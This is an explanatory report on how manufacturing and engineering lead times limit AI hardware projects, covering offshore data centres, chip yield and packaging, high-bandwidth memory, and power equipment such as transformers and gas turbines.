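# How supply chains and physical engineering limit the speed of AI hardware projects, with data centres at sea as the example

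## The steps between a design and a running AI computer

An AI hardware project builds something physical that AI companies need: a processor, a power plant, a data centre (a building full of computers, with the equipment that powers and cools them), or a vessel that carries computers out to sea. These projects take much longer than developing the software they support. Gallino writes in *AI’s supply chain problem* that training and deploying a large language model takes months, while permitting and building the power plant that runs it at scale takes the better part of a decade. Turning a design into a working machine requires manufacturing, shipping, construction and testing, and the order in which these steps must happen largely determines the finish date.

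Engineers usually measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it uses. A kilowatt (kW) runs a small electric heater. The American startup Panthalassa has built a wave-powered vessel with computers on board, Ocean 3, that will generate about 30 kW, according to Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific*. A megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts, and an underwater data centre off Shanghai has a stated capacity of 24 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers*. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts Colossus, a computing cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built, at around 300 MW, and a planned campus in Abilene, Texas, at 1.2 GW. Generating one gigawatt would take more than 33,000 vessels like Ocean 3.

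Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Thirty gigawatts would be around a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

People usually call such projects "AI-driven" because demand for AI pays for them, but the term can also mean that AI systems did some of the engineering. Both are true of OpenAI's first processor, Jalapeño. OpenAI and its partner Broadcom say they took the chip from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the manufacturer, in nine months, with OpenAI's own models helping on parts of the design. This usually takes two to three years, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*. OpenAI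 later estimated that changes its models proposed had cut the circuit area of two of the chip's main units by about 13% and 10%. It also claimed roughly a year of progress in under five months on a processor from the chip company AMD. Human engineers still define what a chip does and how it works, as Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* points out.

One line of OpenAI's June 2026 announcement describes the nine months as running "from design to production", but a heading in the same announcement ends them at tape-out, as does Verdict's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to launch Jalapeño intelligence chip*. Tape-out comes before the factory has made any chips. OpenAI's models began helping with the design in early 2025, and the companies planned the first deployment for the end of 2026. Even on that schedule, the chip would take most of two years to reach a data centre, and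 the nine months to tape-out would be less than half of that time.

### From drawing to operation

The design stage produces circuit layouts for a chip and drawings for a hall or a hull. These must be final before manufacture begins, because a change after tape-out can mean making the chip again. Manufacture also divides the project among more companies. For Jalapeño, Broadcom is responsible for the silicon, and Celestica works on the boards and racks. The transformer that lowers the grid's voltage for the building has its own suppliers. Gallino notes that only a handful of manufacturers, in South Korea and Germany, make the silicon steel inside it.

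Builders can construct the site or hull while the chips and other components are still being made. But they need to know from the designers how much power and cooling the computers will require and how much everything will weigh, and a late change to any of these can mean rebuilding.

Transport needs finished parts and a place ready to receive them. On land this mostly means lorries, but at sea it is more involved. *This startup just raised $140 million to build wave-powered AI data centers*, by Jacobs, describes how Panthalassa assembles its vessels on land, tows them out lying flat and flips them upright in deep water. Installation then puts the computers in their racks and connects power, cooling and network. Builders of sea data centres tend to swap these two stages, fitting the computers in a factory or at the quay before transport, because lifting equipment across open water is harder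 than moving it on land.

Commissioning means testing the installed power, cooling and computing equipment together until it can carry its load. All the earlier stages must be complete, so a hall full of processors can't pass without a transformer. When Epoch AI dates American data centres from satellite images and permits, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to cover interior work, racks and network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, it delays the estimated date until there is evidence of both. Operation is the last stage, and companies date it differently. Some count from the day the site first draws power, others from the day the computing clusters come online.

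### Lead time and the critical path

Lead time is the time from ordering something, or deciding to build it, to having it in working order. In practice, its start and end are both vague, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a note on chip factories. Epoch AI starts counting when investors can credibly signal that they will pay, and stops somewhere between the first chips, most of which may be faulty, and production at full capacity.

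Estimates of how long a data centre takes can differ because they count from different starting points. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports an average American wait of four years for power alone. These figures can both be right. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing becomes visible, whereas "time to power" counts from when a developer first asks the utility for a connection, which may be long before land clearing begins.

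An invented project shows how lead times combine. Suppose the chips take 9 months, a large transformer 30 (close to what Gallino gives for real ones) and the building 15. The developer orders all of them on the first day, and they proceed in parallel. Commissioning takes another 4 months and can't begin until the last of them is ready. The total is

$$\max(9,\ 30,\ 15) + 4 = 34 \text{ months.}$$

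The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the earliest finish date. Here it consists of obtaining the transformer and then commissioning.

| Change to the plan | Last part ready | Computer running | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 30 | month 34 | 0 |
| Building takes 7.5 months | month 30 | month 34 | 0 |
| Commissioning takes 2 months | month 30 | month 32 | 2 |
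| Transformer takes 15 months | month 15 | month 19 | 15 |
| Transformer 15 months, building 7.5 | month 15 | month 19 | 15 |

Halving the building time would not finish the project any sooner, because the hall would still need its transformer. Halving the transformer time would save 15 months. The building and the transformer would then both limit the schedule, so speeding up only one of them would save no more time. If the developer could shorten both without limit, the 9 months for the chips would become the limiting factor, and the project would still take 13 months.

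Builders could start 15 months late and the developer could order the chips 21 months late without moving the finish date. Each gigawatt contains $30 billion of computing hardware, so the developer has an obvious reason to order the chips late rather than let them age in crates. But once that slack is used up, any further delay to the chips delays the whole project.

Real projects don't always follow these steps in order. Developers build very large campuses in stages, so work on different buildings overlaps, and the first building can be running before construction starts on the last. Epoch AI cautions that a developer may want to see the first building work before committing to the next, which would put the steps back in sequence. Lead times also vary. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, while Epoch AI considers one to two years typical, so the typical lead time is longer than physically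 necessary.

### One machine or many

The critical path applies to a single project. For a whole industry, a more useful idea is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits output, so that adding more of any other input doesn't help. If the world's factories can supply transformers for ten sites a year and chips for fourteen, ten sites open. Extra chips wouldn't change that, but transformers for another five sites would raise the number to fourteen, at which point chips would become the constraint. Gallino uses the term loosely when he applies it to transformers, gas turbines and transmission lines together, because one of them will usually run short first at a given site. But he is right that nobody can scale faster than their slowest supplier.

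A long lead time isn't a constraint if the part is ordered early enough. A developer who ordered a transformer 30 months ago, for example, isn't waiting for one today. This is why Gallino argues that when lead times are long and demand is uncertain, the decisive choice is how much manufacturing capacity to build, which is made years before the order.

Latency, the time it takes to build one unit, is different from throughput, the number of units finished in a year. A shipyard that needs twelve months for each hull but starts a new one every week will deliver 52 hulls a year once the first is done. The number of hulls under construction equals throughput multiplied by latency, so this yard has about 52 in progress at any time. With twice the space, workers and steel, it could deliver 104 a year, but each hull would still take twelve months.

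Panthalassa's new factory in Vancouver, Washington, will move the company from building one vessel at a time to an assembly line, and will employ about 50 people when fully staffed, according to KNKX's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026). Clay Dumas, one of its investors, told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that the rate-limiting question is no longer land, permits or the grid, but "Can we build a bigger factory?" That would be true of a company with a finished design, but a bigger factory can't shorten the sea trial that shows whether the design works, and it doesn't help in a year when there are no chips to put on board.

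### Why anyone would build at sea

Data centres at sea come in three kinds, which differ in how much they still need from the land. Picano and Niyato classify them by distance from shore, structure, power source and data link in *Surveying the Evolution from Offshore Data Centers to Autonomous Oceanic Computing*.

A sealed seabed module is a pressure vessel full of servers, cooled by the surrounding water and connected to a cable for power and data. Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran 864 servers off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, used this design, as does the 24 MW facility off Shanghai. Nobody can repair the servers in place. Kshetri (2026) explains in *AI’s land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* that the crew may have to raise the whole module to fix a single machine.

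Moored barges and ships stay at the surface, often beside a quay, where technicians can reach them more easily. They may draw power from the shore or from equipment on board. A test platform in Yokohama, for example, runs on its own solar panels and batteries. The Singaporean company Keppel is building a four-storey floating data centre, and some Japanese firms are looking into converting second-hand ships.

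Free-drifting nodes have no anchor or cable, so each makes its own power and sends results by satellite. The term "drifting" fits Panthalassa's design only loosely, because it steers itself and uses the shape of its hull to turn wave motion into forward movement. The satellite link limits the work a node can do. Training a large model needs many processors in constant, very fast communication, so Data Center Frontier considers inference (running a finished model to answer queries) the more plausible use.

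Developers most often cite the queue for the grid as their reason for going to sea. The average wait for power in the United States is now four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, fell nearly 6,600 MW short of its reserve target for summer 2027, and Gallino attributes 94% of the projected growth in demand there to AI data centres. Going to sea avoids the queue entirely only if the facility generates its own power, because a barge that plugs into the shore still has to wait for a grid connection.

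Scarce land is the main motive for building data centres at sea in a few crowded places. Singapore stopped approving new data centres on land from 2019 to 2022 (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, *Computing at Sea*, 2026). Local opposition is more widespread. In a March 2026 Gallup poll cited by Kshetri, 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own communities.

Seawater cooling saves little or no electricity compared with the best data centres on land. The standard measure is power usage effectiveness, the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so 1.0 would be perfect. Chin and colleagues put Project Natick, which was on the seabed, at about 1.07 and floating platforms in commercial operation at 1.11 to 1.15. They give a world average of about 1.58 for 2023, but an average of 1.09 for Google's data centres on land in 2025. Compared with Google's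 average, the seabed saves about 2% of the electricity and a floating platform saves none. The saving in fresh water is more certain, since seawater cooling uses almost no fresh water.

Developers also promise speed. Chin and colleagues write that a floating module of 20 server racks can go into service within weeks, against 18 to 36 months for a very large data centre on a new site. This compares a small module with a whole campus. The weeks also cover only deployment, after workers have assembled and tested the module on shore, while the 18 to 36 months include putting up the building. The lead time as defined above would also include the time to make the module, its chips and whatever supplies its power.

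## Chip manufacturing: yield, packaging and memory

A data centre at sea needs the same AI chips as one on land, and its builders wait in the same queue for them. An AI chip is a module containing one or more logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), several stacks of memory, and a layer of fine wiring that connects them. Making a module takes five to six months even when every factory has spare capacity. In 2026 most factories have none, and adding capacity can take from less than a year to three years, depending on which part is short.

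### From wafer to module

A factory makes logic dies by building up circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. For each patterned layer, a lithography machine projects light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. Processing an advanced wafer typically takes about three months. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips.

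The factory then tests every die and saws the wafer apart, and the dies that pass go on to advanced packaging. In TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), machines place the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that allows far more connections than a circuit board.

The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of vertically stacked dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They can produce the stacks while TSMC makes the logic dies, but packaging can't begin until both arrive.

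| Step | Usual time | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Making the logic wafer | about 3 months | shows up in the next step |
| Testing and sawing the wafer | 1–4 weeks | 15–50% of the dies |
| CoWoS packaging, assembly and final test | about 8 weeks | 1–5% of modules in the established process, more in the newer one |

The losses and the last two times come from Epoch AI, which estimated yields from analysts' reports and chip specifications because the companies don't publish them.

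### Why large dies fail more often

A speck of dust or a misprinted wire can ruin a die. The simplest yield formula assumes that such defects land at random and independently of one another. If A is the area of a die and D the defect density (the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre), a die has A × D defects on average. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance that it has none:

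$$Y = e^{-A \times D}$$

For an illustrative die of 8 square centimetres and 0.1 defects per square centimetre,

$$Y = e^{-8 \times 0.1} = e^{-0.8} \approx 45\%.$$

On the same production line, 90% of phone processors measuring 1 square centimetre would work. Large dies are expensive because fewer fit on a wafer and a smaller share of those work. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 whole dies of 8 square centimetres, and at this defect density 27 would work.

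Eight square centimetres is also close to the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Designers who want more silicon put two dies in a module, which also helps with yield. Only 20% of single dies of 16 square centimetres would work, so 100 of them would give 20 working dies. A factory could instead cut the same silicon into 200 dies of 8 square centimetres, discard the 110 bad ones and pair up the other 90 to get 45 working pairs.

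The Poisson formula is somewhat pessimistic, because real defects tend to cluster. A scratch can put five defects on one die and leave its neighbours clean, and a die with five defects is no more useless than a die with one. The negative binomial model allows for this with an extra parameter, α, which is small when clustering is strong:

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{A \times D}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

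With α = 2, the same die yields 51% instead of 45%. As α grows, the result approaches the Poisson figure.

Designers recover many more dies by accepting some that are partly broken. An AI processor consists largely of identical computing blocks, so the manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip with slightly fewer. Suppose that 6 of the 8 square centimetres hold such blocks and the other 2 hold shared circuits that must all work. If each defect in the first area ruins one block, the share of usable dies depends on how many missing blocks the designer will accept:

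| Faulty blocks accepted | Usable dies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 80% |

Accepting still more faulty blocks gains little, because defects in the shared circuits alone ruin 18% of the dies. The designer has to allow for faulty blocks from the start, because a specification that requires every block on the die to work leaves none to spare.

### Yields multiply

Packaging adds its own losses. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, builds its Blackwell modules from two processor dies and eight memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. That makes ten parts for the machines to place. If each placement succeeds 99% of the time, the share of good modules is

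$$0.99^{10} \approx 90\%.$$

One module in ten fails, even though each placement almost always works. The failed module usually can't come apart again, so one bad joint also wastes the nine parts that were fine. Epoch AI builds this into its estimate of how many wafers a given number of modules requires:

$$\text{logic wafers} = \frac{\text{modules}}{\text{modules' worth of dies per wafer} \times \text{die yield} \times \text{packaging yield}}$$

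In the example above, a wafer carries 60 dies, enough for 30 two-die modules. A die yield of 72% and a packaging yield of 90% reduce that to 19 modules.

A failure late in production costs more than an early one. When a die fails the wafer test, only that die is lost, but a bad joint in packaging also wastes the memory, which is now the most expensive part. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13–14%, according to Epoch AI. The four largest designers spent about $47 billion on logic, memory and packaging in 2025. If one more percentage point of packages had failed, they would have lost roughly $470 million of parts and work.

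HBM has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a stack works only if all its joints do. If, for illustration, each joint had a 99% chance of working, the yield would be 92% for a stack of 8 memory dies, 89% for 12 and 85% for 16. Taller stacks are therefore harder to make. The same arithmetic explains why suppliers test each stack before it leaves the factory. A module with eight untested 12-die stacks would depend on 96 joints in the memory alone, and only 38% of such modules would have no bad stack.

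### The ramp, and what a late design fault costs

A new production line takes time to reach full output. During this ramp, the factory adds machines and wafers while its engineers track down the causes of defects, which matters as much as the added capacity. For the 8-square-centimetre die, the Poisson formula gives a yield of 9% at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 20% at 0.2 and 45% at 0.1. Reducing the defect density from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore produces about five times as many good dies from the same number of wafers.

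This learning takes time because engineers need wafers to learn from. They can inspect partly finished wafers, but a change to one of the first steps can still take three months to show up in a tested die.

TSMC's newest process, which it calls 2-nanometre (nm), shows how long a successful ramp takes. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2025, and the process accounted for 3% of TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. 张's *台积电法说会*, a report on the company's October 2026 call with investors, says TSMC blamed the ramp for most of a 1.3-point fall in its third-quarter gross margin and expects capacity to more than double in 2027. Customers have to start much earlier. Dolphin Research, paraphrasing TSMC's July call, says they need about five years to choose a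 process and bring it into volume production, including test chips and joint development.

A design fault can set back a production ramp. Simulation catches many faults before tape-out, but some only appear when the factory makes or packages the chip in quantity. The designer then has to find the cause and correct the layout, and the factory needs new masks. New wafers must go through the full three months of processing, followed by testing and packaging. The delay is shorter if the fault is in the upper layers, because the factory can hold back half-finished wafers and complete them with the corrected masks.

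Nvidia had a yield problem in 2024 with Blackwell, which it had announced that March. Blackwell was the company's first AI processor to join two large dies in one module, and it used a new variant of TSMC's packaging, CoWoS-L, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer. In early August, the press reported that a design flaw would delay large shipments by three months or more. At the end of the month, Nvidia told investors that it had changed a Blackwell mask to improve yield and would begin ramping up production in its fourth fiscal quarter, which started in late October. It also wrote off some low-yielding Blackwell material. In October, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the chips had worked but the flaw had kept the yield low, and that the fault was entirely Nvidia's, not TSMC's.

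Epoch AI says the mask change had solved the yield problem by late 2024, though it assumes that CoWoS-L still yielded less than the older CoWoS-S through 2025. Nvidia reported about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter ending January 2025. The fault therefore delayed Blackwell by months rather than years, partly because the basic design worked and the correction was small.

The delay probably changed which chips customers received more than how many. Nvidia sold roughly 680,000 of its older H200 chips in the last quarter of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. The four largest designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity that quarter, so the industry could not have made many more modules of any kind. A company with no other chip to sell would have fared much worse.

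The reported difficulty with Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, is testing. Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the generation that includes the H200, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to supply-chain reports cited by Tom's Hardware. At that rate, a tester that once checked 700 modules a day would check 100, so the factory would need more testers to maintain its output. Modules are also getting bigger. TSMC told investors in October that it was already producing packages five times the area of a single lithography exposure, with very good yield, and developing ones of nine and fourteen times, 张 reports. TSMC gave no figure for the yield. Larger packages generally hold more parts, so each placement has to become more reliable to keep the overall yield the same.

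### Which part is in shortest supply

Logic dies, packaging and HBM come from different production lines, and a shortage of any of the three can limit chip output. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the environmental cost of AI video, reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI had earlier published an estimate with matching figures, in very similar words.

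Epoch AI estimated these shares because nobody publishes them. It calculated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. It used Micron's market-size figures for memory and analysts' reports of capacity for packaging. It then multiplied the number of chips each designer sold by the materials each chip needs. A fuller version of the model gives slightly different figures of 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic, but logic's share is still far lower than the other two.

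A high share doesn't prove a shortage, however, because AI designers are almost the only customers for CoWoS and would buy most of the output even if half the capacity were idle. The quarterly figures are more informative, because Epoch AI compares demand with total capacity. The four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–25, but 83–86% from the following spring as TSMC added lines. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. American export controls had cut Chinese buyers off from HBM, and each new chip carried more of it, from 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H100 to 288 on the B300. Packaging was therefore the binding constraint first, and memory replaced it during 2025.

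Logic capacity was also tight, despite AI's low share of it. TSMC's factories ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). But phone and computer makers also buy these wafers, so AI companies could get more by outbidding them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" for this reason, and expects it to tighten as Rubin and other new chips move to 3 nm, TSMC's most heavily booked process.

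Suppliers and buyers disagree about what most limits the supply of AI chips in 2026. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a review of filings and earnings calls from 42 companies, concludes that memory is the current limit. All six memory and storage companies in the review had sold out. The review estimates the packaging shortfall at about 20%, shrinking to about 10% by the end of the year. Yet on TSMC's July call, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said, "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it's limiting my customers' growth." *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports the same call. On the previous call, management had named wafers as the most limiting factor, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that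 all three production lines were in short supply.

TSMC can judge the supply of its own wafers and packaging, but it doesn't sell HBM, so its statements can't show whether memory is a tighter constraint than either. Prices are better evidence. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* reports that the contract price of DRAM rose by 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026 and by another 58–63% in the second, while the amount Micron sold grew by only a few per cent. With prices tripling in six months, manufacturers would have sold more if they could easily have increased output. Nvidia's binding supply commitments also rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly to secure memory.

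HBM is therefore the most likely binding constraint for the industry as a whole in 2026, though packaging and 3 nm wafers are almost as scarce. An individual company can be limited by something else. For example, a startup may have bought memory but have no slot on a packaging line.

### How fast each part can expand

Packaging capacity has grown fastest. The machines are simpler than those for logic and arrive sooner. Their lead times, once three to six months, are now around eight months according to Tom's Hardware, or at least seven to nine according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below are outside estimates and reported plans. The last figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which repeats it from a Taiwanese news site.

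| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000, or about 130,000 | Epoch AI; AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027, planned | at least 200,000, or 227,000 | Chen; Tom's Hardware |
| By 2028, planned | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

Packaging capacity has roughly doubled each year since 2024, and plans for 2027 would nearly double it again. Whether that ends the shortage depends on when in the year the new lines start. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that the research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to want an average of 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month from TSMC in 2027. If monthly capacity rises steadily from between 106,000 and 130,000 wafers at the start of the year to between 200,000 and 227,000 at the end, it will average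 about 153,000 to 179,000. On those numbers, supply would fall short for most of 2027 and catch up with demand late in the year. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* also expects packaging to stop limiting supply during 2027, while AsiaAI.FYI advises chip designers to plan for a bottleneck until at least 2028.

Some of the demand can go to other suppliers. DIGITIMES expects the packaging companies ASE and Amkor to handle 466,000 wafers of similar work in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, mostly for server processors that TSMC has no room for. Amazon plans to use Intel's rival technology, EMIB, for some of its Trainium 3 chips from the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a later processor in 2028. Changing supplier takes time because the designer has to adapt the module to the new process and test it again.

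Logic takes longer, because it "takes two to three years to build a new fab", or chip factory, as Wei said in remarks quoted by t.media. TSMC had completed the structure of its second Arizona fab by October 2026 and was installing the machines, but it expects production to begin only in the third quarter of 2027, 张 reports. That leaves at least eight months for installing and testing equipment before production starts and output can ramp up.

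TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction in October 2026. One 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should start production in the first half of 2027. The company has just decided to add another there for the first half of 2028, less than two years after the decision. This is quicker than Wei's two to three years, but TSMC was already building in the same city and may have done some of the planning before the announcement.

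Upgrading an existing factory avoids the wait for a new one to be built. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers and shifting work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. The gain is limited because every machine that moves to 3 nm stops making 5 nm chips, which include Blackwell.

Spending more doesn't remove the wait for machines either. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, and its estimate of the equipment it needs almost doubled in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* reports that equipment for the chip industry now takes 12 to 24 months to arrive, up from about 6. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it expects to raise its output by about 30% in 2027.

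The faster way to make more HBM is to switch wafers from standard DRAM, but a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard memory. Moving 10% of the world's DRAM wafers to HBM would cut the supply of standard memory by 10% and add only about a third as many gigabytes of HBM. This would raise the price of standard memory for makers of phones, computers and servers, including AI servers, which also need it.

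The slow way to increase supply is to build new factories, and none will add capacity before 2027, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*. Epoch AI notes that some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. Such offers reduce the risk that a manufacturer builds a factory and then finds no buyers, but the factory still takes years to build and reach full production. Micron's chief executive said in June that he couldn't yet see when supply would catch up with demand. SK hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to bring the worst shortage in the memory industry's history, and he expects demand to exceed the company's capacity until after 2030.

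## Power equipment, construction and delivery to the site

AI chips need a building with power and cooling, and some of the equipment for that takes longer to get than the chips. *Short circuit* (Bazilian and Baker, 2026) describes two new data centres in Silicon Valley that were finished but couldn't start operating because the equipment to supply them with electricity wasn't available.

Most data centres take their power from the grid. A high-voltage line ends at a substation, where a large power transformer lowers the voltage to a level the site's cables can carry. Switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers in metal cabinets, divides the supply among the buildings and cuts off any circuit that develops a fault. Smaller transformers beside each hall lower the voltage again. A site with its own power plant needs most of the same equipment, and often a generator step-up transformer,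 which raises the generator's output voltage.

Nearly all the electricity that reaches the computers turns into heat. Pumped water carries the heat away, and chillers (large refrigeration machines, often on the roof) cool the water before it goes round again. Electricians and pipefitters connect the equipment on site. During commissioning, crews test each machine alone and then the whole system. They use load banks, large electric heaters that stand in for the computers, and cut the main supply to check that the backup takes over.

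### Lead times in 2026

In the second quarter of 2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for large power transformers, 144 for generator step-up transformers and 44 for switchgear, according to a survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie reported in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) was still using the two transformer figures in August 2026. It compares them with the roughly two years needed to build a data centre, which is about 24 weeks less than the average wait for a large transformer. The wait for the largest transformers has reached four years, according to analysts quoted in pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

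Large gas turbines take longer still. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the American manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. In December its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that the company was selling production slots for 2030 and 2031 and had sold several for 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. A new customer therefore waits three to six years.

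*Why AI's Future Depends on the Supply Chain* (Logistics Viewpoints, 2025) reports that a grid connection typically takes three to five years in the areas of three large American grid operators. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the wait is now seven to ten years in several cities. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data centre forecasts, and their article mainly disputes how many American projects are late.

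| What the site needs | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average (mid-2025) | Power Magazine |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average (mid-2025) | Power Magazine |
| Generator step-up transformer | 144 weeks on average (mid-2025) | Power Magazine |
| Largest transformers | up to 4 years (May 2026) | pv magazine |
| Large gas turbine from GE Vernova | 3–6 years (December 2026) | MarketBeat |
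| Grid connection | 3–5 years, or 7–10 in some cities | Logistics Viewpoints; Knuhtsen and colleagues |

### How a backlog becomes a longer wait

Building a transformer doesn't take two and a half years. Most of that time passes before work on it begins, while the factory completes earlier orders:

$$\text{lead time} \approx \frac{\text{orders not yet started}}{\text{units finished per year}} + \text{time to build one unit}$$

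Suppose a factory finishes 100 transformers a year, takes six months to build each one, and has 50 orders that it hasn't started. A new customer waits a year. If orders rise to 150 a year and the factory can't expand, the queue grows by 50 each year. After three years it contains 200 orders, and the next customer waits two and a half years, although each transformer still takes six months to build.

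If orders then fall back to 100 a year, the wait stays at two and a half years, because the factory completes orders only as fast as new ones arrive. If output rose to 150 a year while orders stayed at 100, the queue would take three years to return to its old length. Lead times can therefore stay long well after demand has stopped growing.

GE Vernova's gas turbine orders and reservations rose from 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026 to 116 GW in the second and 122 GW in the third, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*. The company expects at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, which Strazik said would effectively mean it was sold out through 2032. Delivering 150 GW from 2028 to 2032 would take 30 GW a year, the capacity that GE Vernova plans to reach by 2030, so the 2032 date depends on the expansion succeeding. At 25 GW a year,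 the same orders would fill the factories until the end of 2033.

Some of the turbines on order may never be built. About 90 GW of GE Vernova's expected 150 GW will be firm orders and the rest mostly reservations, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. Schick's *164.000.000.000 Euro an Aufträgen* reports that GE Vernova's German competitor, Siemens Energy, has commitments for 104 GW, of which 65 GW are binding. Long waits also encourage customers to book before they are ready, which makes the queue longer. Some developers now pay extra for a production slot before they have settled on a site.

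Power Magazine also reports that some equipment brokers say there is no real transformer shortage and buyers cause their own delays by the way they purchase. This is more plausible for the small distribution transformers that serve single buildings and streets, where availability has improved. For large ones, Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supply would fall 30% short of demand in 2025. But other suppliers may have capacity when a buyer's usual ones don't. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that American developers have quietly begun buying from Chinese manufacturers, which suggests that some of those manufacturers had capacity to spare.

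### Why factories expand slowly

Transformer manufacturing needs a lot of capital and has historically earned low margins, and American manufacturers underinvested for years before the present boom. Expanding production takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a large transformer plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. A company that builds a factory to meet a boom may open it after the boom has ended and have to pay for idle machines.

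Turbine manufacturers have some reason to share this worry. Siemens Energy took orders for only 2 GW of gas turbines in the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, although the bank Berenberg attributed this to timing. The Japanese investment company SoftBank has ordered just under 8 GW of power equipment from GE Vernova for one site in Ohio. It recorded a $3.7 billion charge after revising its purchasing plans for several data centre projects, including that one. GE Vernova says the Ohio project is going ahead. It had collected more than half the contract's value before shipping any equipment, so SoftBank carries much of the risk. Strazik said the industry had never experienced a market like this one. However, he saw no need to invest more than planned to meet current demand, despite a queue that may soon reach 2032.

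As in chip manufacturing, new machines take time to reach full output. GE Vernova expects to install about 80% of the equipment for its turbine expansion by the end of 2027, but new machines typically take another six to twelve months to reach their planned output. Winding the coils of a large transformer is still mostly skilled manual work, so a new factory also has to train people before it can produce much.

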